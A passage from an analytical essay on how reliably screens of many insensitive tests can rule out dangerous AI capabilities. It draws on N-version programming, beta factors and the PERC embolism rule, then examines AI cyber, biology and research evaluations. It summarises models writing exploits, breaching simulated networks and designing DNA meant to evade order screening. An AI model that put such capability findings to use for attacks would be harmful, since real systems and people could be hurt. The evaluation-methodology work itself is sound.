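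combined sensitivity = 0.8 × (1 − 0.625⁹) ≈ 0.79

The negative likelihood ratio is now 0.21, so a negative screen is about five times weaker as evidence. The difference between the two cases grows slowly.

| Number of probes | Sensitivity if independent | Sensitivity with the blind spot | Negative likelihood ratio if independent | Negative likelihood ratio with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
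| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 51% | 49% | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 83% | 72% | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 96% | 79% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 99.9% | just under 80% | 0.0008 | 0.20 |

Adding more probes with the same blind spot cannot raise the sensitivity above 80% or lower the ratio below 0.20. More sensitive probes would not help either. If each one caught 50% of capable models instead of 30%, but all still missed the same fifth, nine of them together would still catch just under 80%.

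The blind spot is also hard to notice. Each probe has the same sensitivity in both cases, so testing the probes one at a time would not reveal it. Testing them in pairs would help very little, since two probes together catch 49% instead of 51%. The correlation between any two probes among capable models is only about 0.11, which an evaluator could easily dismiss as negligible, but with nine probes it multiplies the share of missed models by five.

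### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Software engineers have studied whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes a vote on the output. The method relies on different programmers making different mistakes, as a screen relies on different probes missing different models. An input on which many versions fail corresponds to a capable model that many probes miss.

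Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the method's central assumption. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated test cases. They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests.

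Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, we would expect about 126 such inputs if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The overlap between some pairs of programs was much larger still. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs in the whole experiment, and one Irvine program also failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

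About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task used. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification.

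The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise instead of the method as UCLA had developed it. They objected that the task was small, the testing was inadequate and the programmers were students. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

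In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because faults in quite different parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input. Many of the faults in their experiment had done so. The UCLA group had not published failure rates or tested whether its programs failed independently. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, had tested for independence and also rejected it. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the group that ran that analysis.

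Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on independence itself, because their critics offered no data on joint failures. Neither experiment settles whether a much better development process would make shared failures rare. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults further and concluded that minor changes in how people develop the programs would probably not make much difference.

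Combining programs still greatly reduced the average failure rate in the experiment. According to the reply, groups of three programs deciding by majority vote failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about 0.0001% of inputs, some 40 times lower than the observed rate. But *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

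Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that interest in the method has recently revived because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program.

### Why separate work does not give separate failures

Knight and Leveson's programmers worked apart, so communication between them cannot explain the shared failures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered another explanation, that some inputs are harder than others. They defined the difficulty of an input, θ, as the share of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on it. On any given input, two programs written separately fail independently, so both fail with probability θ². Across randomly chosen inputs, however:

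probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what the answer would be if the programs failed independently. The second term is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if the coins were independent.

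The effect is much larger when failures are rare and fall on a few hard inputs. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and each remaining input causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as the 0.0034% expected if their failures were independent.

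Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a majority vote would need to bring its failure rate below one in a billion. For the mix of easy and hard inputs that they thought reasonable, it would need 17, whereas the independence formula gave five. In another of their examples, some inputs caused at least half of all possible programs to fail, so the failure rate levelled off at five in a million, however many programs voted.

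A screen works the same way if θ stands for the share of probes that miss a given capable model. In the nine-probe example, θ is 1 for a fifth of capable models and 0.625 for the rest. The variance of θ is 0.0225, which is also the covariance between any two probes.

Uneven difficulty can weaken a screen even if every capable model has some chance of being detected. Suppose that half of capable models pass each probe 50% of the time, while the other half, perhaps because they are only just above the threshold, pass it 10% of the time. Each probe still has a sensitivity of 30%, but nine probes together reach only 81%, because each model in the second group has a 39% chance of failing all nine. Adding probes still helps, but it takes 22 to reach 95%, compared with nine if the results were independent.

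### The beta factor

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other hazardous systems have long had to estimate how often equipment and its backups fail together. Their simplest tool is the beta factor, the probability that when one component fails, its backups fail too from the same cause. A beta of 0.1 means that in one of every ten failures, all the backups fail as well.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reports that the values for which engineers claimed to have data ran from 0.07 to 0.4. In his example, a system works as long as two of its three components do, and it must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands if the components failed independently, but only about five times with a realistic allowance for common causes.

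In the nine-probe example, each probe misses 70% of capable models, and all nine share 20 of those 70 percentage points, so the blind spot corresponds to a beta of about 0.29. With a beta of 0.07, the nine probes would catch about 92% of capable models, and with a beta of 0.4 about 71%. The catch rate therefore depends on how many misses the probes share, an assumption that is easy to leave out. These figures are not a forecast for AI, because the hardware values come from equipment that rarely fails, and AI probes might share many more of their misses, or fewer.

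Littlewood also doubts that beta stays the same as components improve. Engineers may find it easier to remove faults that affect one component than faults that affect all of them, and common causes would then make up a growing share of the remaining failures. AI evaluators could have the same problem if they make each probe more sensitive only to models it already sometimes catches, because this doesn't help them detect the models that every probe misses.

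### Tests that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that the same inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption by letting the programs come from different methods of development, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method, A or B, then has its own difficulty for every input:

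probability that both fail = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two programs can fail together less often than independent programs would. This happens when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B.

Two coronavirus tests mentioned in *Aggregating multiple test results* could work this way. A PCR test detects the virus itself and is likely to be negative once the infection has cleared. An antibody test detects the body's response, which can take weeks to develop. If one test misses someone because it was taken too early or too late, the other would often catch them.

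Such a choice can raise the combined sensitivity of the nine-probe screen from 81% to 97%, slightly above the 96% that independence would give. As before, there are two equal groups of capable models, where the first passes each probe 50% of the time and the second only 10%. If four of the nine probes are replaced with another kind, for which these rates are reversed, every probe still has a sensitivity of 30%, but each group now passes some of the probes 50% of the time.

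Deliberate variety usually helps even if it doesn't make the covariance negative. Littlewood and colleagues explain that, for two versions of given average reliability, the worst case is Eckhardt and Lee's assumption that difficulties are identical for both. They also report that, if a system fails only when every version fails, it is best to spread the versions evenly over the available methods, other things being equal. For example, splitting five versions over three methods as two, two and one is better than three, one and one. This result applies to an any-positive screen, which misses a dangerous model only if every test misses it, but not to majority votes, where variety can make a system worse.

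Pairs of methods often differ in quality as well as in similarity. A pair of very different methods may do worse than a pair of similar ones if one of the different methods is poor. Two mediocre methods can also make a better pair than the two that are best individually, so an evaluator who chose probes only by their separate sensitivities could pick the wrong set.

It is harder to show that tests miss different things than to make them look different. When Littlewood and Miller divided Knight and Leveson's programs into two groups by university, they found a positive correlation between the groups' difficulties, meaning that inputs that were hard for one group tended to be hard for the other.

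The correlation was negative in data from another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. If evaluators could justify it for a set of probes, the independence formula would give a cautious estimate of the screen's sensitivity. Otherwise the formula may well overestimate it, and the nine-probe example shows that the error can be large even when any two probes seem almost unrelated.

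## How low must the base rate be?

The residual probability after a negative screen depends on the base rate, p, as well as on the negative likelihood ratio, LR. Multiplying the odds before testing, p / (1 − p), by LR and converting the result back to a probability gives:

residual probability = (p × LR) / (p × LR + 1 − p)

A screen that catches 30% of capable models and never gives a false alarm has an LR of 0.7. If the base rate is 10%, a negative result lowers the probability that a model is capable to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.90), or 7.2%. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be capable and the screen would miss 70 of them, so 70 of the 970 models with a negative result would be capable.

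The formula also works backwards, from an acceptable residual probability to the sensitivity a screen needs. The table assumes perfect specificity.

| Base rate | Sensitivity needed to get below 1% | Sensitivity needed to get below 0.1% | Independent 30% probes needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% | 13 |
| 20% | 96% | 99.6% | 9 |
| 10% | 91% | 99.1% | 7 |
| 5% | 81% | 98.1% | 5 |
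| 2% | 51% | 95.1% | 2 |

At a base rate of 2%, a screen can miss almost half of capable models, and a negative result will still bring the probability that a model is capable below 1%. But the screen only halves a risk that was already small. A screen with false alarms has to be more sensitive, because fewer harmless models test negative alongside the capable ones it misses. To get from 10% to below 1%, a screen needs a sensitivity of 91% if it has no false alarms, but 95.5% if its specificity is 50%.

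The nine-probe screen from the previous section has an LR of 0.04 if the probes miss independently, and 0.21 if one capable model in five is invisible to all of them.

| Base rate | Residual probability, independent misses | Residual probability, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9% | 17% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 0.08% | 0.4% |

At a base rate of 10%, whether a negative result can lower the probability of a dangerous capability below 1% depends on the size of the screen's blind spot. Adding more of these probes can't lower the likelihood ratio below 0.20, and even at 0.20, a negative result brings the probability below 1% only if the base rate is below 4.8%.

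### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The 1% target is only an example. Suppose a developer must choose between stronger safeguards and none, and no further testing is possible. Let p be the probability that the model is capable, B the harm the safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the loss they would cause if it is not. The safeguards are worth having when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or when p is above C / (B + C). A limit of 1% therefore implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and a limit of 0.1% implies that it is 999 times as bad.

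Usually another test is possible. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two threshold probabilities of disease for deciding when a doctor should use one. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and let the result decide.

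For an AI developer, the treatment would be stronger safeguards and the test could be a long exercise on a simulated network. If T is the cost of the exercise, the thresholds are:

lower threshold = [(1 − specificity) × C + T] / [(1 − specificity) × C + sensitivity × B]

upper threshold = [specificity × C − T] / [specificity × C + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

If B is 1,000, C is 10 and T is 5, all invented values, and the exercise is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, the lower threshold is 0.7% and the upper one is 3.7%. A developer who starts with a 10% probability that the model is capable, and has no screen, should apply the safeguards at once. After a negative nine-probe screen with independent misses, the probability falls to 0.4%, and the developer can skip both the safeguards and the exercise. With the blind spot it falls only to 2.3%, so the exercise is worth running. This assumes that the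 exercise catches 90% of the capable models that the screen missed. An exercise with the same blind spot would catch fewer of them.

B is the hardest of these quantities to estimate for AI. It also falls mostly on other people, while C and T fall on the developer, so a developer that considers only its own share would accept too high a residual probability. The limit must also account for the number of models it will apply to. If 20 models a year each pass with a residual probability of 1%, the chance that at least one is capable is about 18%, assuming the cases are independent.

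### The PERC rule

Emergency doctors use an explicit threshold to rule out pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It can be fatal, but its symptoms, such as chest pain and breathlessness, are common and often have another cause. The standard first test is a blood test for D-dimer, a substance left behind when clots break down. Many people without a clot test positive and then need a CT scan, which exposes them to radiation and to a contrast dye that can damage the kidneys.

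Kline, Mitchell and colleagues (2004), in *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients*, used Pauker and Kassirer's method to estimate a test threshold of 1.8%. Below that probability, a patient is better off without the D-dimer test, because the expected harm from the scans and treatment that may follow outweighs the benefit of finding a clot. They then looked for bedside criteria that would identify such patients. Starting with 21 variables recorded for 3,148 patients, they kept eight, now known as the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria, or PERC. A doctor checks whether the patient:

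- is 50 or older
- has a pulse of 100 or more
- has a blood oxygen level below 95%
- has swelling in one leg
- is coughing up blood
- has recently had surgery or a serious injury
- has had a clot in the lungs or a deep vein before
- takes oestrogen

PERC is an any-positive screen: one "yes" makes the rule positive, and the patient goes on to the usual tests. Most of its criteria are insensitive. Geersing, Takada and colleagues (2022), in *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, pooled patient records from 23 studies. Among 930 patients with an embolism who had come to an emergency department on their own initiative, 42% had a fast pulse, 27% had had a clot before and 5% were coughing up blood. Half were 55 or older. The combined rule still catches about 96% of cases, so it is a better precedent than the meningitis triad for combining many insensitive signs. However,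 its specificity is about 25%, so about three quarters of patients without a clot still need the blood test.

Of the first low-risk patients on whom Kline, Mitchell and colleagues tried the rule, 8% had an embolism. Among those who were negative on all eight criteria, 1.4% did. That is below the threshold, but the upper end of the margin of error, 3.0%, is above it.

A later and much larger study, *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria* (Kline, Courtney and colleagues, 2008), enrolled 8,138 patients in 13 emergency departments, 12 in the United States and one in New Zealand. Within 45 days, 6.9% were found to have a clot in the lungs or a deep vein. The rule alone had a negative likelihood ratio of 0.17. Before any test results came back, each doctor also gave a rough estimate of the probability of embolism. In 1,666 patients, the estimate was below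 15% and the rule was negative. Fifteen of these patients had a clot and one other died of cancer, a combined rate of 1.0%, with the upper end of the margin of error at 1.6%.

Doctors in that study still tested everyone, so it could not show what happens when they rely on the rule. *Effect of the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria on Subsequent Thromboembolic Events* (2018) reports a randomised trial that did, in 14 French emergency departments. It included only patients whose doctors thought an embolism unlikely. Of the 962 patients in the PERC group, one (0.1%) had an embolism that doctors missed at first and found within three months, compared with none in the control group. In the PERC group, 13% of patients had a CT scan, compared with 23% in the control group. Doctors diagnosed an embolism at the first visit in 1.5% of the PERC group and 2.7% of the control group. That difference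 could be due to chance, or the rule may have missed some small clots that never caused trouble.

### The same rule where the disease is commoner

Kline, Courtney and colleagues warned that a likelihood ratio of 0.17 lowers the probability of disease below 1% only if fewer than 6% of patients have the disease. The formula gives a limit of 5.6%, or 9.7% if the probability only has to fall below the 1.8% test threshold.

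Hugli, Righini and colleagues (2011), in *The pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC) rule*, applied the rule to the records of 1,675 patients from six European emergency departments, 21.3% of whom had an embolism. Of the patients with a negative result, 5.4% had an embolism, three times the test threshold. They concluded that the rule could not safely exclude embolism where the disease is relatively common.

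Most of this failure comes from the base rate. With the American ratio of 0.17, a base rate of 21.3% leaves 4.4% of the negative patients with an embolism, well within the margin of error around 5.4%. Hugli and colleagues give a much worse ratio of 0.70, but it does not fit their other figures. It would have left 16% with an embolism, and their counts imply a ratio of about 0.21.

Geersing and colleagues found the same pattern in their pooled data, where they combined PERC with a standard score for low risk.

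| Setting | Average base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Embolism after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who came to emergency care themselves | 7% | 95.7% | 22% | 1.1% |
| Patients referred to hospital by another doctor | 20% | 97.6% | 12% | 6.0% |

The rule was slightly more sensitive in the referred patients than in the other group, but its negative results were about five times as likely to be wrong. Its negative likelihood ratio was about 0.2 in both groups.

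The European results have a second explanation. Freund, Rousseau and colleagues (2015), in *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, objected that Hugli and colleagues had used old records and included patients at every level of risk. Among the low-risk patients in that study, 6.4% of those with a negative result had an embolism, no lower than in the whole group. But Hugli and colleagues had identified these patients with a score that shares several items with PERC, so the score and the rule partly measured the same thing.

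The American figures show a milder case of this overlap. Among patients whose doctors had put the probability below 15%, 3.0% actually had a clot. Multiplying those odds by 0.17 predicts that 0.5% of those with a negative result would have one, but 0.9% did. Based on the published counts, the rule's ratio among these patients was only about 0.29, probably because the doctors had already taken the pulse and earlier clots into account. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake by setting a low base rate because a model's early version failed some probes, then counting the final version's failures on the same probes as fresh evidence.

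### Where a base rate for an AI model could come from

A hospital can estimate the base rate of embolism from last year's patients. The nearest equivalent for a new AI model is to count how many earlier models had the dangerous capability. If none of ten did, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability for the next one at (0 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 8%. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, since a true rate of 26% would still produce no capable models among ten about one time in 20. The rule also treats the new model as another draw from the same pool, although its developer built it to be better than the last one. Finally, the count depends on knowing that the ten earlier models really lacked the capability, which the probes alone can't establish.

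The immediate predecessor's scores give a closer comparison, but a large difference between the models may not show up on easy tests. On small, single-skill tasks in simulated network attack, Irregular measured an average success rate of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. On tasks in evading detection, the two scored 51% and 52%. Astra succeeded more than twice as often as Sol on Irregular's hard challenges, a much larger difference than someone who saw only the other scores would have expected.

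Capability indices, which combine scores on many benchmarks into one number, take account of general improvement. An evaluator could look up how often earlier models with a similar index were capable. This requires earlier models on both sides of the threshold, so it does not work for a threshold that no model has yet crossed. An index can also miss a jump in one skill because it averages over many. An evaluator can use scaling trends, which relate performance to computing power or release date, to extrapolate a steady rise in scores, but still has to guess which score corresponds to the threshold.

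Trends are more useful for models that trail others than for those at the front, which have no leader to be compared with. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI found that open models, whose weights can be downloaded, trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network. If no closed model had a capability seven months ago, the base rate for a new open model is presumably low. The true lag may be somewhat shorter, because AISI had not tuned its tests to bring out the open models' best performance.

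Expert forecasts are the remaining source. Experts can combine all of this evidence with what they know about how the developer trained the model, but their estimates can be badly wrong too, as AISI found with its own test.

### How quickly a base rate can go out of date

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the tests, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

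| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). Both Astra models did things AISI had not seen in its earlier networks, such as forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools.

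AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the version of GPT-6.2 Astra it tested from November 10 to 13 was not yet public. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore do not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. Switching off the safeguards is reasonable when testing what a model can do, but the lack of defenders and the setup error made the task easier than a real attack on a well-run network.

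Before the Astra models, an evaluator who looked at Sol's failures could have given Sol's successor a low base rate. OpenAI had placed Sol at High, below its Critical threshold. Suppose the evaluator chose 2% and the nine-probe screen with the blind spot came back negative. The residual probability would be 0.4%. If 50% had been the right base rate for a model with Astra's training, the same negative screen would leave 17%, and the evaluator could not detect the error from the screen's results.

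Success on Zero Energy is not the same as reaching the Critical threshold, although AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached it. One dramatic jump also does not show how common such jumps are, but even uncommon jumps can matter. If one new generation in ten brings such a jump, the base rate for each new generation is about 10%, even when its predecessor is far below the threshold.

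Smaller changes between versions of the same model can also make a base rate obsolete. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version. A base rate should therefore apply to the exact version the developer plans to release.

### If the base rate is only a guess

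A sceptic could object that every base rate for a new AI model is a guess, and that putting it into a formula only makes the answer look precise. A developer that wants to release a model can guess 2% and a critic 40%, and no count of past cases will show which is right.

Rough guesses can still be informative. In the 2008 embolism study, doctors put each patient into one of three bands without a scoring system.

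| Doctor's estimate | Patients | Actual share with a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 5,425 | 3.0% |
| 15% to 40% | 2,182 | 10.4% |
| Above 40% | 531 | 31.1% |

The doctors got the order right but set the upper two bands too high. Kline and colleagues could tell because they followed up thousands of patients. AI evaluators could also record their estimates and check them later, but they see only a few new leading models a year and often never learn for certain which ones had the dangerous capability.

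The better reply to the sceptic is that nobody has to agree on one number. An evaluator can calculate the highest base rate at which a negative screen still gets below the limit, and then ask only whether the true base rate is above or below that value. For a limit of 1% and perfect specificity, the break-even values are:

| Screen | Negative likelihood ratio | Break-even base rate |
|---|---|---|
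| One probe with 30% sensitivity | 0.70 | 1.4% |
| Nine such probes, shared blind spot | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| Nine such probes, independent misses | 0.04 | 20% |

If everyone involved puts the base rate between 1% and 4%, a negative nine-probe screen rules the capability out even with the blind spot. If their estimates run from 30% to 60%, the screen does not rule the capability out even if the probes miss independently. Rough estimates are enough in both cases. Between 5% and 15%, the answer depends on whether the probes share a blind spot, so the evaluators should investigate that instead of arguing about the base rate. Break-even values also make it harder to hide a convenient guess, because a developer relying on the screen with the blind spot would have to say openly that, before testing, it thought there was less than a 4.6% chance that its newest model had the capability.

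This reply works only if the whole range lies on one side of the break-even value. After a jump like the one from Sol to Astra, an honest range for the next leading model might run from 2% to 50%. An evaluator who cannot exclude 50% needs a screen with a sensitivity of about 99%, and good evidence that the sensitivity is that high.

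## Which AI tests are specific, and which are sensitive?

To reach a sensitivity of 99%, a screen needs tests that nearly every capable model passes. Passing hard, realistic tasks, such as the simulated company networks, is strong evidence of a capability, but failing them is weak evidence against it because a capable model may well fail. Almost every capable model should pass quizzes and short component tasks, so failing those is better evidence that a model lacks the capability, but many harmless models pass them too.

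Classifying the tests in this section as specific or sensitive is a matter of judgement. Nobody has measured their sensitivity, because that would require a group of models known to have the capability, and for most thresholds evaluators have no such group. They have to reason from what the task involves and what the capability seems to require.

Whether a test is specific or sensitive also depends on which capability it is meant to detect, because a task that makes up all of one dangerous capability may be only one step in another. ExploitBench, which tests attacks on software, therefore appears twice in the table.

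| Test | Task | Capability in question | More informative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Work out why a laboratory procedure failed | Helping people with basic training make a known biological weapon | Failure |
| RNA design task | Learn from data which RNA sequences work, then design better ones | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon | Failure |
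| ExploitBench, top level | Turn a known browser flaw into the power to run any code | Writing working attacks on software | Pass |
| ExploitBench, top level | The same | Running whole cyber operations without human help | Failure |
| CoBench | Find the causes of past engineering problems at Anthropic | Replacing Anthropic's research staff | Failure |

### Biology: a quiz and a design task

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, some with images, about what went wrong in laboratory work with viruses. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of scientific benchmarks, puts the average score of expert virologists at 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions from their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored 43.8%, higher than 94% of the experts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), which describes the company's tests of the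 model, reports a score of 58%.

The whole test would cost only about $130 if a model wrote 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question. This assumes a price of $40 per million output tokens, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives for a newer model.

Failing the quiz would be informative, because a model that can't tell why an experiment failed would be a poor guide for someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. Passing it proves much less. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the virologists' average, but when biologists and other experts worked with it on longer projects, they found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological questions and found only a weak to moderate correlation between what a model knew and how usable its harmful answers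 were.

Whether a test is specific or sensitive depends as much on its pass mark as on its task. Anthropic treats a score at or above the expert average as notable, which is sensible for raising an alarm but not for clearing a model. If a model as good as a typical virologist counts as capable, and virologists' scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of such models would score below the mark. A pass mark for ruling out dangerous capabilities should be a score that nearly every expert beats.

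The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, reports scores on 108 questions about errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI took the multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA and rewrote them so that models had to answer in their own words. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience also took the test. Their median score was 42%, and every model in the comparison scored lower. But about half of the scientists also scored below 42%, so a model that scores below it could still be as useful as one of them. The open-ended format is more realistic, but it makes the test harder, which probably lowers its sensitivity.

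The RNA design task is closer to research. A model receives RNA sequences with their scores from an experiment, but isn't told what the experiment measured. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. The evaluators check how well the predictions match the real scores and how well the best design performs. Dyno Therapeutics, which provides the task, has given it to 57 people since 2018, with a limit of two to three hours. Each model gets two hours of computer time and a million tokens per attempt. At the Mythos 5.2 price, eight attempts would cost at most about $320, plus the cost of the computer and the grading.

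Mythos 5.1 did better at prediction than 90% of the human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat them all. Anthropic calls the task an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient", of the ability to design new biological sequences. Failing it would therefore be evidence against that ability, but only if the pass mark were low enough. Anthropic's lower mark is the 75th percentile of the human participants, so three quarters of them missed it. As with the virology quiz, Anthropic uses the mark to flag notable ability, not to clear models.

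Some tests have both low sensitivity and low specificity. In one, a model designs DNA fragments intended to get past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten viruses. Anthropic warns that the grading may reject designs that would work and accept designs that would not, so neither a pass nor a failure is reliable evidence. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

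### Cybersecurity: exploits for real software

An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner did not allow. ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build an exploit. Automatic checks award up to 16 points for progress, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. The checks repeat the attack with the computer's memory arranged in different ways, so a model cannot succeed by copying a memory address it happened to see into its exploit.

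Mythos 5.1 reached the top level in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. It averaged 11.8 points per run, and 12.6 when the software prompted it to keep trying. Anthropic gives no human baseline. A run can last 300 turns, and if each run used a million output tokens, 410 runs would cost about $16,000 at the Mythos 5.2 price.

Reaching the top level is strong evidence that a model can write exploits, because it is hard to do by luck or cheating. But a model that plainly has this ability failed in 46% of runs, and a less able model could fail far more often and still be dangerous. The lower levels are more useful for ruling out the ability, because a model that can't make the program crash is unlikely to take control of it.

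Whether a test is specific or sensitive depends on the threshold. To reach the higher of Anthropic's two cyber tiers, a model must run complete operations on its own and develop new methods of attack. Writing an exploit for a known flaw is one step in such an operation, and Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier despite its scores. The simulated company networks are closer to the whole task that the higher tier requires.

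How much a result reveals also depends on which part of a task the evaluator scores. In another Anthropic test, OSS-Fuzz, a model searches fully patched open-source programs for unknown flaws and then tries to exploit them. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 each found at least a crash in 79% to 80% of attempts. But Mythos 5.1 gained full control of 17 programs, Mythos 5 of 13 and Opus 5 of only four. An evaluator who counted only crashes would have thought the three models equally dangerous.

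### AI research: CoBench

Anthropic requires stronger safeguards if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. CoBench is one of its tests for the first condition. A model receives a copy of Anthropic's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date, and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. A language model grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified.

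Only Anthropic has these records, so an outside evaluator could not build the same test. Preparing the records and problems presumably accounts for most of the cost.

Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its staff would score at least 85%, and possibly much more. Mythos 5.1 scored below 85%, somewhat better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5.

This failure is evidence against full replacement if the 85% mark is right. Anthropic estimated that mark and can't check it against a model that could replace its staff, because no such model exists. Engineers solved every problem in the test, but the person who solved each one may have been the one who knew that part of the system best. A good researcher who faced all the problems alone might score below 85%. The test also ranks models imperfectly. Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work,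 even though Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

The nonprofit evaluator METR tested Mythos 5.1 on other research tasks before its release. The model did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, where it could measure its progress at every step. It fell short of experts in open-ended research and in judging conceptual arguments. METR suspects that real AI research depends more on this kind of judgement, because feedback is often slow and expensive. If so, failing the tasks that need judgement is stronger evidence that the model can't fully automate AI research than passing the training contest is that it can.

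### Prerequisite tests

The virology quiz, the RNA task and CoBench can all serve as prerequisite tests. A prerequisite test checks for something a capable model must be able to do, so failing it is evidence against the capability. These tests take few resources to run, and a single good one can be as useful for ruling out a capability as a large collection of insensitive tests.

If 98% of capable models pass a prerequisite test and half of the models below the threshold fail it, the test's negative likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.50, or 0.04. Nine independent probes, each with 30% sensitivity and no false alarms, give about the same combined ratio if all nine come back negative. At a base rate of 10%, failing the prerequisite test lowers the probability that a model is capable to about 0.4%.

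It is tempting to run several such tests and clear a model as soon as it fails one. This reverses the any-positive rule, since the model now has to pass every test to count as positive, and each extra test gives a capable model another chance to slip up. If the tests are independent, the share of capable models that five of them wrongly clear is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096, or about 10%

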